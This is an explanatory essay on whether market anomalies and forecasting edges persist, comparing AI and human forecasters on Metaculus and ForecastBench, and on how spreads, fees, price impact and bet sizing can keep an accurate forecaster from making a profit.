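The comparison is imperfect because many of the 29,000 ratios measure much the same things as the published predictors, so a trader who reads about one ratio will also erode the returns on its near-copies. The timing is inconclusive too. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest patterns in data from 1963 to 1980 held up fully until 2004 and then fell to 40% of their original strength. But most of the papers they cite for those patterns appeared between 1996 and 2008, so the drop fits both explanations. McLean and Pontiff, whose data end in 2013, still found a 53% decline after removing everything that affected all predictors in the same month. Traders probably did compete these returns away, but it is uncertain how much they relied on the journals to do so.

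Evidence from other countries also suggests that publication alone is not enough to shrink an anomaly. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Traders elsewhere could read the same journals, but Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading kept them from acting on what they read.

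Other researchers doubt that the decline is as large as it looks. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, argue that some decline is to be expected even if nobody trades on the research, because an estimate that stood out partly by luck will usually be smaller next time. They cite Chen and Zimmermann, who correct for this and find a fall of only 12% after publication.

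Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen also found that 82.4% of the predictors they tested hold up statistically, compared with 35% in an earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang. Differences in the data and in how they built the portfolios raised the figure to 55.6%, and leaving out predictors that had never been significant raised it to 61.3%. Adjusting returns for each portfolio's exposure to the overall market accounted for the rest of the increase. (Kelly and Pedersen work at AQR.) Their result is compatible with Chen and Welch's, because a predictor can be statistically sound over many decades and still have earned almost nothing since 2006 in the stocks that large investors can trade.

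### Skill that investors can't profit from

A fund manager's edge may also survive without benefiting the fund's investors. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) shows how this can happen when managers differ in skill. In the model, a manager's costs per dollar rise as the fund grows, because good ideas run out and large trades move prices. Investors estimate each manager's skill from past returns and put money into any fund they expect to beat the index after fees.

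Suppose investors think a manager can beat the index by 5% a year before costs. Her costs are 1% of the fund for every $1 billion she manages, and she charges a 1% fee. With $1 billion in the fund, investors expect to beat the index by 3%, so they add money. They stop at $4 billion, when costs of 4% and the 1% fee use up the entire 5%. A less skilled manager, who can beat the index by 2%, attracts $1 billion on the same terms. Investors in both funds now expect only to match the index, but the better manager collects $40 million a year in fees and the other $10 million.

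The better manager can earn more by actively managing only $2.5 billion, the amount at which her skill adds the most value, and putting the rest in the index. Investors will then keep adding money until the fund reaches $6.25 billion, when their expected advantage disappears, and her fees will rise to $62.5 million.

In Berk and Green's model, when a skilled fund manager has a good year, investors raise their estimate of her skill and send her more money, which brings their expected return back down to that of the index. Past returns therefore don't predict future ones, even though her skill is real. The model shows that skilled managers can produce the lack of persistence that many economists had taken as a sign of mere luck.

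Managers' skill is harder to estimate. In an earlier version of the paper, Berk and Green (2002) fitted the model to data on fund flows and survival, and concluded that about 80% of active managers had at least enough skill to earn back their fees. They inferred this figure from the model rather than measuring skill directly. They also don't model where the managers' gains come from. Active investors as a group earn roughly the market return before costs, so those gains must come at the expense of other active investors. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles changes in a fund's size that come from its investment returns, and proposes an alternative.

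### Mispricing that lasts

Traders may also leave a known mispricing alone because betting against it is risky. Suppose a share worth $50 trades at $100. A hedge fund that sells it short will make $50 a share if the price falls to $50. But if enthusiastic buyers first drive the price to $150, the fund will be down $50 a share, and its clients may withdraw their money before the price falls. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage.

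McLean and Pontiff's data fit this explanation. Returns were higher for predictors that relied on stocks that were hard to trade, or whose prices moved a lot for company-specific reasons. Chen and Welch's comparison of small and large stocks also fits it. The remaining edges are mostly the ones that are expensive or risky to use, as one would expect if traders had already taken the easy ones.

A few well-known patterns have lasted even among large companies. Chen and Welch report that predictors based on profitability still earned about 0.25% a month on average after 2005. Two variants of momentum, the tendency of stocks that have done well to keep doing well, earned about 0.5%. Momentum strategies sometimes crash, so part of that return may be a reward for risk.

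Defenders of market efficiency often explain anomalies as rewards for risk. If they are right, publicizing an anomaly shouldn't reduce its returns much, since investors who learn that a stock is risky have no reason to rush into it. Chen and colleagues checked 36 predictors that the original papers had explained as rewards for risk. These lost about 71% of their returns after the original samples ended, compared with 42% for the others. The difference between the groups is only marginally significant, but a loss of 71% is hard to reconcile with a stable reward for risk.

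### The dispute over the 2020 crash

The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument about market efficiency outside universities. On 19 February 2020 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed at a record high, although China had sealed off Wuhan four weeks earlier. By 23 March it had fallen 34%. Some private investors, who had read the same news as everyone else, had expected the crash and sold their shares or bought put options, which pay out if prices fall below a set level. Some of them and their readers concluded that prices had failed to reflect public information and that the efficient market hypothesis was wrong.

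The size of the fall makes the critics' case look stronger than it is. On 20 February Italy had only a handful of known cases, and health authorities had contained several earlier outbreaks of other diseases. If investors thought there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by 34%, that would have justified a discount of only 3.4%, which is compatible with a record high.

Suppose one investor put the chance at 30% and sold. The crash was three times as likely under her estimate as under the market's. That is weaker evidence for her estimate than two heads in a row would be that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. The size of her profit adds little to this evidence. A put option that costs $1 and has a one-in-fifty chance of paying $50 is fairly priced, but its owner will look skilled if it pays.

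Selection weakens the evidence further, because somebody predicts a crash almost every year and people hear mostly from those who turned out to be right. The sellers also had to decide when to buy back. The S&P 500 had its best month in more than thirty years in April 2020, while the pandemic was still spreading, so anyone who waited for good news about the virus missed much of the recovery.

The price on 19 February may still have been wrong. The reports from Wuhan were public, but working out what they meant for share prices took time and some knowledge of epidemics. Grossman and Stiglitz's model predicts that investors who do such work will earn something in return, so a few well-prepared investors could have had a real edge. To demonstrate it, they would need many such predictions, recorded in advance and scored whether or not they came true. Forecasting tournaments collect this kind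 of record.

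## Forecasting tournaments: how the best forecasters bunch together

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions, waited to see which came true, and found that the experts did little better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later identified a small group of people who did much better, and called them superforecasters.

Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but not yet on conditional forecasts, which ask what will happen if some other event or decision happens. As the leading forecasters get closer in skill, luck explains more of their ranking.

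### Peer scores in an improving field

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, ranks tournament entrants by peer score. This is based on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who says 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. To get her peer score, Metaculus subtracts the average log score of everyone else on the question from hers and multiplies the result by 100 (*Scores FAQ*). The peer scores on a question therefore add up to zero.

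Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and a forecaster says 75%. Her expected peer score depends on what the others say:

| Everyone else's forecast | Her expected peer score |
|---|---|
| 60% | +8.5 |
| 70% | +1.9 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 80% | −0.7 |

Her forecast is equally good in every row, but she loses more than three quarters of her lead when the others move from 60% to 70%. The expected penalty for an error grows roughly with the square of the error, as it does for the Brier score, so small differences between forecasters add very little to their scores. The forecaster who says 52% about the bill when everyone else says 50% can expect a peer score of 0.08.

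One of Metaculus's own bots, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, stayed nearly the same for a year while Metaculus kept running tournaments with newer competitors. It came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Metaculus made small changes to the bot's prompt and news source, and ranks also depend on when the other entrants join, but such a fall is hard to explain without better opponents.

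*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out that ranking people against each other also gives them a reason to keep good methods and new evidence to themselves. Yet sharing them would improve the group's combined forecast.

### Copying the crowd

A crowd forecast is usually better than most of the forecasts that go into it. Suppose five people give an event chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If it happens, their Brier scores average 0.11, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.51 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. The average forecast wins by 0.02 either way, because

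penalty of the average forecast = average penalty − variance of the forecasts,

and the variance here is 0.02. The crowd's advantage over its typical member comes from the members' disagreement, so it too shrinks as they bunch together.

Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The formula isn't exact for medians, but the published forecast has averaged a peer score of 12.9 and ranked in the top ten on the site's main leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, according to Metaculus. Anyone who copied it faithfully would do about as well without researching any questions.

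Metaculus therefore hides the crowd forecast for a while after many tournament questions open, and sometimes gives extra weight to forecasts made during this period. This rewards people who work out an answer for themselves. Once the crowd forecast appears, a skilled forecaster can add to her lead only by improving on it or reacting to news before the crowd does.

A tournament forecaster with new information may have more time to benefit from it than a trader would. A trader can move a price on her own by buying more, but a tournament entrant submits one forecast among many and hardly shifts the median. The crowd forecast catches up when other people find the same information.

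Copiers can delay this further. Suppose 50 people have all said 60%, and news then raises the true chance to 80%. The simple median moves once more than half of them have updated. If 50 copiers are also at 60%, the median doesn't move until all 50 of the original forecasters have updated. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduces the delay. So copying takes some of the rewards from the people who do the research and can also make the public forecast slower to update.

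### When only first place pays

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes. But an entrant who values second place no more than last is trying to maximize her chance of coming first, not her expected score.

A hypothetical contest has 50 independent questions and 100 entrants, who all know that each event has a 60% chance of happening. If they all say 60%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a draw for the prize. If one entrant says 61% on every question while the rest say 60%, she beats them all when at least 31 of the 50 events happen, which has a probability of about 45%. Her exaggeration makes her expected Brier score worse by only 0.0001.

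The others can do the same. If several of them say 61%, someone will do better by saying 62%, and others will go below 60% in the hope that fewer events happen than expected. The winner will probably be someone who happened to exaggerate in the right direction, so her forecasts will be a poor guide for anyone who hires her afterwards.

Lichtendahl and Winkler found in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than the ones she believes. This incentive to exaggerate is strongest when the entrants are equally good. A forecaster with a large edge will probably win by reporting honestly, so she has little reason to gamble.

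In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018), Witkowski and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the organiser holds a lottery for one point on each question. An entrant's chance of getting the point rises in proportion to how far her score exceeds the others' average, and whoever collects the most points wins. An honest forecast gives her the best chance of each point, so she has no reason to exaggerate. However, the lotteries add more luck to a contest that already involves a lot of it.

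Metaculus takes a simpler approach and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total peer score, with nothing for negative totals. This encourages gambling much less than a single prize does, but still rewards it somewhat. Suppose a forecaster can expect a total of 200 points, or can gamble on an equal chance of 100 or 300. Her squared score averages 50,000 if she gambles and is 40,000 if she doesn't, so gambling raises her expected prize by about a quarter. With more questions, her expected total grows faster than the effect of luck on it, and the advantage of gambling fades. For this reason, Metaculus describes the method as essentially proper for tournaments with enough independent questions.

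### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters since 2024. It picks ten people with excellent records, called Pros, and hides their forecasts from the bots. It selects the ten best bots using only questions that the Pros did not answer, so that a bot can't get into the team through luck on the questions used to compare the teams. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

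The head-to-head score is the peer score with only two participants. The first five seasons in this table come from Metaculus and the last from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
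| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by p = 0.935) |

For scale, if every event had a 50% chance and the Pros forecast 50%, a bot that always forecast 79% would trail them by 20 points. The gap would be 1.25 points for a bot that always forecast 58% and 0.26 points for one that always forecast 54%.

The bots did not improve steadily. Their poor results in early 2025 may be partly because Metaculus added multiple-choice and numerical questions, which the bots handled poorly. The Pros also had practice working as a team. By spring 2026 the bot team was slightly ahead on the 21 numerical questions, too few to prove much. The Pros did better on 64% of all questions that season, but when the bots did better, they tended to win by larger margins.

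The summer result is a statistical tie, which doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. A p-value of 0.935 on a gap of 0.26 points implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could be several points ahead or behind. If the true gap is 0.26 points, Metaculus would need about 600 times as many questions for the expected result to reach two standard errors. The evidence that bots have improved since Q2 2025 is much stronger, because the confidence intervals for that season and spring 2026 do not overlap.

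Individual results are just as close. In spring, the best Pro averaged 25.3 points against all the other entrants, and the bot in tenth place, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. Pros took nine of the top ten places that season. In summer they took six, including the top four. The best people may therefore still have a small edge over the best single bots.

AI looks stronger in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly. In spring 2026, people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That summer, an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

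A Cup has only about fifty questions, so one win is weak evidence of who is best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the standings on 20 August, when a bot led with 661 points and two people followed with 621 and 588. In Metaculus's spring match between the two teams, the gap on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, luck alone would typically separate two equally good forecasters by about 130 points over fifty questions, roughly three times the leader's 40-point margin. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches.

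Rankings can also flatter a forecaster for answering a lot of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, which is about the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

### The parity claim on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the other main comparison of AI with people. Each round has 250 market questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics. The institute turns Brier scores into an index,

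index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. According to Harford, superforecasters had an index of 68.9 in autumn 2026 and the best AI forecaster had 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the benchmark is right, it happened somewhat sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and the others, from xAI and Google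 DeepMind, had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. With p-values this high, the institute could not show a difference, though there may still be one. It says that its results fit parity better than a win for AI.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it does this by comparing each forecast with the market price, so the result depends on who beat the market by more, on different questions up to two years apart. A change in market accuracy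 since 2024 would therefore bias the comparison, against AI if markets have become more accurate and against the superforecasters if they have become less so.

Good Judgment's other evidence is weaker. It cites a Financial Times test in which an AI only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, and the AI relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by giving a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse, and one meeting isn't enough evidence that 100% was the better forecast. Good Judgment also mentions the Pros' large leads over the bots on Metaculus, but those leads had disappeared by 2026.

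The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The results should show whether the old human scores are out of date, but they will not show how much of the AI systems' accuracy comes from the market prices they are given.

### What a price-copier would score

Entrants in ForecastBench's tournament see a market price, usually about ten days old, for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best model on these questions, had largely copied those prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

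Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, calculated what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged. The shown prices have an average Brier score of about 0.0845, which gives an index of

100 × (1 − √0.0845) = 70.9.

On the date when forecasts were due, market prices were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0769 and an index of 72.3. An AI that can search the web might find and copy these newer prices instead. The post's figures for August 2026 allow a comparison on market questions alone:

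| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The baseline models do hardly better than constant 50% forecasts unless they are shown the price. Seeing it helps them a lot, but they would do better still by copying it unchanged. Copying the price achieves about 85% of the improvement in Brier score that Cassi's system makes over constant 50% forecasts, so the entrants are competing over the remaining 15%.

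Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. This correction is needed because if enough entrants try, some will look better than the market by luck.

The test compared the 442 with the newer price from the due date, although the post describes them as having done worse than the price they had been shown. Someone who copied the shown price would trail the newer one by 0.0076 on average, and could be counted among the 442 without having made the price any worse. A fairer comparison is with the score for copying the shown price, which was 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. This count ignores luck, but it supports a similar conclusion, that most entrants would have done at least as well by copying.

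In the institute's own account, Bastani and colleagues confirm the main assumptions behind this analysis, which are that the benchmark adjusts market questions by the market's Brier score and that entrants see the older price. Dominus calculated the counts from the institute's published forecasts.

Two forecasters beat the newer price before the correction for multiple tests: Cassi's system by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these results need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, although their result rests on only 57 questions. The argument is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out after it had topped the leaderboard, largely on the same questions. Both probably have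 some edge over the market price, but its size is very uncertain.

Changes in the index can also be misleading. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market price hadn't changed. The questions in the pool had become harder, and the institute's conversion lowered everyone's index.

### How much is left to predict

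The leaders may have bunched together because nobody can do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor made roughly this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They said that much of the error in forecasting events such as elections comes from chance, and that people are already near the limit of accuracy. They therefore predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams.

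Older evidence for a low ceiling comes from Goel, Reeves and colleagues, who compared prediction markets with simple statistical models in 2010. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes the results. For American football, the model used only home advantage and the teams' win-loss records, yet the markets' typical error was just 3% smaller. For films' box-office takings, the model used the number of screens and Google search volume, and the markets' error was 6% smaller.

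Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in that August 2026 post that sport is a bad guide to world events. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch predictable games. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' advantage over the simple model was still only about 4%.

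Alexander's main counterevidence is that skilled forecasters on Metaculus beat always forecasting 50% by 0.13 in Brier score, compared with 0.04 in the football data. But much of that 0.13 may require no skill. In the Q2 2025 bot tournament, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as No, so someone who forecast 20% every time would have scored 0.16 instead of 0.25, an improvement of 0.09. Alexander is right that world events are easier to predict than football games, but this doesn't show how much anyone could improve on today's best forecasters.

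He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%, and makes three rough estimates of the limit, using events that the market puts at 50% and that do happen. The best possible AI would give these events an average forecast of 54% if it improved on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models. The average would be 56% if its lead matched the one that Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, has over ordinary superforecasters, and 62% if it matched the lead of chess programs over human champions. These estimates rest on analogies and rough arithmetic, and nobody knows whether forecasting resembles chess in this respect.

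An AI would need a large edge over the market to raise the average forecast for events that happen from 50% to 54%. Suppose the market puts a set of events at 50%, while the AI forecasts 64% for half of them and 36% for the other half, and both of the AI's figures are correct. More of the events in the first group happen, so the AI's average forecast for the events that happen is 54%. Its Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. The same calculation gives advantages of about 0.03 and 0.06 for Alexander's other two estimates.

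The strongest AI forecasters that Gu and colleagues tested beat market prices by 0.003 to 0.008. Alexander's estimates are higher partly because he considers only events at 50%, where there is most room to improve. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where a forecaster can gain little. Even so, his lowest estimate would leave room for considerably larger edges than today's on the most uncertain questions.

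## Why an accurate AI forecaster can still lose money

A forecaster can beat the market price on Brier score and still lose money. She pays a little more than the market price when she buys, the exchange charges a fee, and large orders move the price against her. She may also wait months for her money. A bad rule for sizing bets can also turn good forecasts into losses.

### Spreads and fees

When the market price is 50 cents, the best offers to buy and sell may be 49 and 51 cents. The forecaster who knows that the bill has a 52% chance must pay 51 cents to buy at once, which halves her 2-cent edge. NexusFi, a website for traders, gives example gaps between these offers of 2 cents in a busy market and 10 to 20 cents or more in an obscure one. With a 10-cent gap, she would pay 55 cents for a contract worth 52.

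Suppose, though, that somebody will sell to her at 50 cents. Kalshi charges takers, the traders who accept an existing offer, a fee per contract of

0.07 × P × (1 − P),

where P is the price in dollars. At 50 cents the fee is 1.75 cents, which leaves her 0.25 cents. The standard deviation of one bet is still about 50 cents, so her expected profit reaches two standard errors when

0.0025 × √n / 0.50 = 2, which gives n = 160,000.

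At 100 bets a day, that would take more than four years.

Kalshi filed this formula with its regulator in 2022, and a comparison by the trade publication InGame (2026), updated in September, gives the same 1.75 cents. Some markets have different rates, according to Kalshi's *Fees* page. Kalshi charges nothing when a contract pays out, but a trader who sells early pays a second fee. Buying and selling at about 50 cents therefore costs a total of 3.5 cents in fees, which is more than the forecaster's whole edge.

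Very small orders cost even more per contract. Under Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* rules, the exchange rounds most customers' balances down to a whole cent after each trade. Someone who buys a single contract at 50 cents therefore pays 52 cents, which leaves her with no edge.

She can save most of the fee by posting her own offer to buy at 50 cents and waiting for a seller. Kalshi charges these traders, called makers, only in some markets, at a quarter of the taker rate according to the data vendor 0xinsider. It can extend the fee to more markets. In August, Tupikova (2026) reported in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* that the fee now applied to parlays, which combine several outcomes in one bet.

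Other exchanges charge less. According to Prediction Hunt, a vendor's blog, Polymarket charges takers 1 cent on a political contract priced at 50 cents and charges makers nothing. The *Trading Fee Schedule* for Polymarket's separate US exchange lists a taker fee of 0.1% of the purchase price, or 0.05 cents on a 50-cent contract.

| How she buys at 50 cents | Fee (cents) | Edge left (cents) | Bets to reach two standard errors |
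|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, no fee | 0 | 2.00 | 2,500 |
| Maker, Kalshi's fee | 0.44 | 1.56 | 4,100 |
| Taker, Polymarket politics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| Taker, Kalshi | 1.75 | 0.25 | 160,000 |
| Taker, Kalshi, one contract per order | 2.00 | 0 | never |

The maker rows are too optimistic, because a maker can't choose when somebody accepts her offer. Suppose that nine times in ten she buys while the bill's chance is still 52%. The tenth time, news that a key senator will vote no has just cut the chance to 30%, and a seller who has heard it sells to her before she can withdraw the offer. On average, she pays 50 cents for contracts worth 49.8 cents.

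### Price impact

So far the forecaster has been able to buy as many contracts as she likes at 50 cents. Suppose instead that the price rises by 1 cent for every 1,000 she buys. Without fees, she buys 2,000 contracts, which takes the price to 52 cents. Her average edge is 1 cent per contract, so she expects to make $20.

With Kalshi's taker fee, she has to stop after 250 contracts, when the price reaches 50.25 cents. Her average edge is then an eighth of a cent, and her expected profit is 31 cents. The fee takes seven eighths of her edge on the first contract but 98% of her total profit, because she earns less on each contract and can also buy fewer of them. The most she can make from one market is

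(edge after fees)² / (2 × price rise per contract).

A bigger bankroll doesn't help once she has bought all the contracts worth buying. Research costs can also exceed the profit from a trade. Scott Alexander paid $8 for a single forecast from the AI company FutureSearch, according to Astral Codex Ten. That would be worthwhile for someone who expects to make $20 from the forecast, but not for someone who expects to make 31 cents.

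In the busiest markets, price impact matters less than fees. River Markets, which has an interest in selling trade execution, describes an order for 50,000 contracts on Kalshi that raised the average price by 0.11 cents, or about $55 in total. The taker fee was $598, compared with $155 for a maker. Large mispricings are probably more common in obscure markets, where a much smaller order can move the price by several cents.

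### How much to bet

Somebody who bets her whole bankroll every time will eventually lose it, even with a large edge. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For a contract with price q and true chance p, she should stake the fraction

(p − q) / (1 − q)

of her bankroll. Her long-run growth rate per bet is then approximately

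(p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)).

For the bill, she stakes 4% of her money and it grows by 0.08% per bet. Growth depends on the square of the edge because someone with half the edge stakes half as much and also earns half as much on each dollar staked. A fee therefore does far more damage to growth than to profit per contract:

| True chance, at a price of 50 cents | Bets to double her money, no fee | Bets to double her money, Kalshi taker fee |
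|---|---|---|
| 51% | 3,500 | never |
| 52% | 870 | 55,000 |
| 55% | 140 | 330 |
| 60% | 34 | 50 |

These figures assume she knows the true chance. If she thinks the bill has a 54% chance when it has 52%, she will stake 8%, and her money won't grow. She is on the right side of the bet, but the swings in her bankroll cancel the gains.

When a forecaster uses Kelly betting on a contract with two outcomes, her bankroll's growth rate before costs equals her advantage over the price in log score. An overconfident forecaster can therefore go broke even when she picks the right side of the bet. Suppose she says 90% when the true chance is 60%, and the contract costs 50 cents. She makes money on average from each contract, but under the Kelly formula she stakes 80% of her bankroll, which typically shrinks by a quarter with each bet. Many bettors stake only half the Kelly amount for this reason. If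 their probabilities are correct, they still get about three quarters of the growth.

### From a better score to a profit

Gu and colleagues worked out when a better score guarantees a profit. Their relation between score and profit, for someone who bets in proportion to her disagreement with the price, gains a third term once her order moves the price:

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

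With the Brier score, the score gap is how much better the trader's forecast scores than the market price, and the divergence is the squared difference between her forecast and the price. The liquidity loss is the extra amount she pays because the price moves.

In the bill example, the score gap and the divergence are both $0.0004. If her purchase of 0.04 of a contract pushes the price steadily from 50 to 52 cents, she pays 51 cents on average, and the liquidity loss is also $0.0004. Her profit then equals the score gap, as it always does in markets run by an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a formula tied to a scoring rule. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the liquidity loss depends on the offers that other traders have posted.

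Because of the divergence, the forecaster who says 90% can make money even though her score is worse than the market's. Adding her divergence of 0.16 to her score gap of −0.08 gives a profit of $0.08 on the 0.8 contracts she buys.

An accurate forecaster can also lose. One of Gu and colleagues' cases has three possible outcomes, which could be candidates in an election:

| Candidate | Price | Her forecast | True chance |
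|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cents | 61% | 5% |
| B | 89 cents | 39% | 10% |
| C | 1 cent | 0% | 85% |

Her forecasts are poor, but they have a better expected Brier score than the prices. If she bets only where she disagrees most with the price, she buys A for 10 cents and gets back 5 on average. Her advantage is knowing that B is overpriced. If she bets on all three in proportion to her disagreement, she also bets against B, and expects to make roughly 72 cents for each contract of A she buys.

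In another case, a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market loses an average of 28% of her money when she bets by the Kelly criterion. She gives a 4% chance to an outcome that has a true probability of 80% and a market price of 10 cents. Her log score is worse than the market's, so this is a case of a more accurate forecaster losing money only if accuracy is measured by Brier score.

Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster with a better expected Brier score than the price makes money on average by betting in proportion to its disagreement with the price, as long as the liquidity loss is no larger than the divergence. Other proper scores have their own versions of this rule. They also prove that any essentially different rule loses money in some cases where the forecaster is more accurate than the price, even in a market without costs.

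For a single yes-or-no contract, any bet on the same side will do, but the size of the bets matters when she makes many of them. Suppose ten contracts all cost 50 cents. For nine of them she says 52% and the true chance is 46%. For the tenth she says 80% and is right. Her average Brier score is better than the market's, because her advantage on the tenth outweighs her nine small errors. But if she buys one of each, she expects to lose 36 cents on the nine and make only 30 cents on the tenth. If she instead buys 0.04 of each of the nine and 0.6 of the tenth, she expects to lose 1.4 cents on the nine and make 18 cents on the tenth.

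The theorem concerns average profit, not risk, and it assumes that the forecaster is more accurate than the price at which she can buy. After a 1-cent half-spread and a 1.75-cent fee, the forecaster in the bill example would pay 52.75 cents for a contract worth 52 cents, so she shouldn't bet.

### Waiting for the money

Kalshi holds traders' stakes until a contract's outcome is known. If that takes a year, a 2-cent edge on a 50-cent contract returns 4%, about what a savings account might pay. The taker fee reduces the return to 0.5%.

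Kalshi reduces this problem by paying interest on customers' whole balance, including open positions, according to Whirligig Bear's *A quick survey of prediction market fees*. But a trader can't use money tied up in one bet for another. With 4% of her bankroll in each contract, she can hold at most 25 at a time. If the contracts are independent and each takes a year to resolve, she needs about 35 years to double her money, even without fees, compared with about 35 days if each takes a day.

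Slow payouts can also keep a price wrong. Suppose everyone knows that an event won't happen this year, but the Yes side costs 4 cents. To profit, a trader has to buy the No side for 96 cents and wait a year to gain 4. If the exchange pays no interest and she can earn as much elsewhere, she has no reason to make the trade, so the price can stay at 4 cents, which the public reads as a 4% chance.

AI forecasters may have their largest edge on these slow contracts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading models were more accurate than Kalshi's prices long before an event resolved, but less accurate in the final hours, when traders reacted to news faster than the models did. A trader can close her position early if the price moves towards her forecast, but then she pays the second fee.

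A few large traders may soon be able to put up less than the full amount on some contracts. Tupikova (2026) reported in September, in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*, that Kalshi's clearing house had asked the US regulator to allow this. The change would raise those traders' return on contracts that are slow to settle, but it would not help a small trader with the same forecast.

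### What AI forecasters have earned

Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news and market data and then asks for probabilities. They simulated a $1 bet on every market, on whichever side looked better value according to the model. These results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Money back per $1 bet |
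|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market and still lost almost 6 cents per dollar. Its lead of 0.003 could easily be luck, since each score has a margin of error of about 0.006. The betting rule probably also hurt its returns, because it puts as much money on a one-point disagreement with the market as on a thirty-point one.

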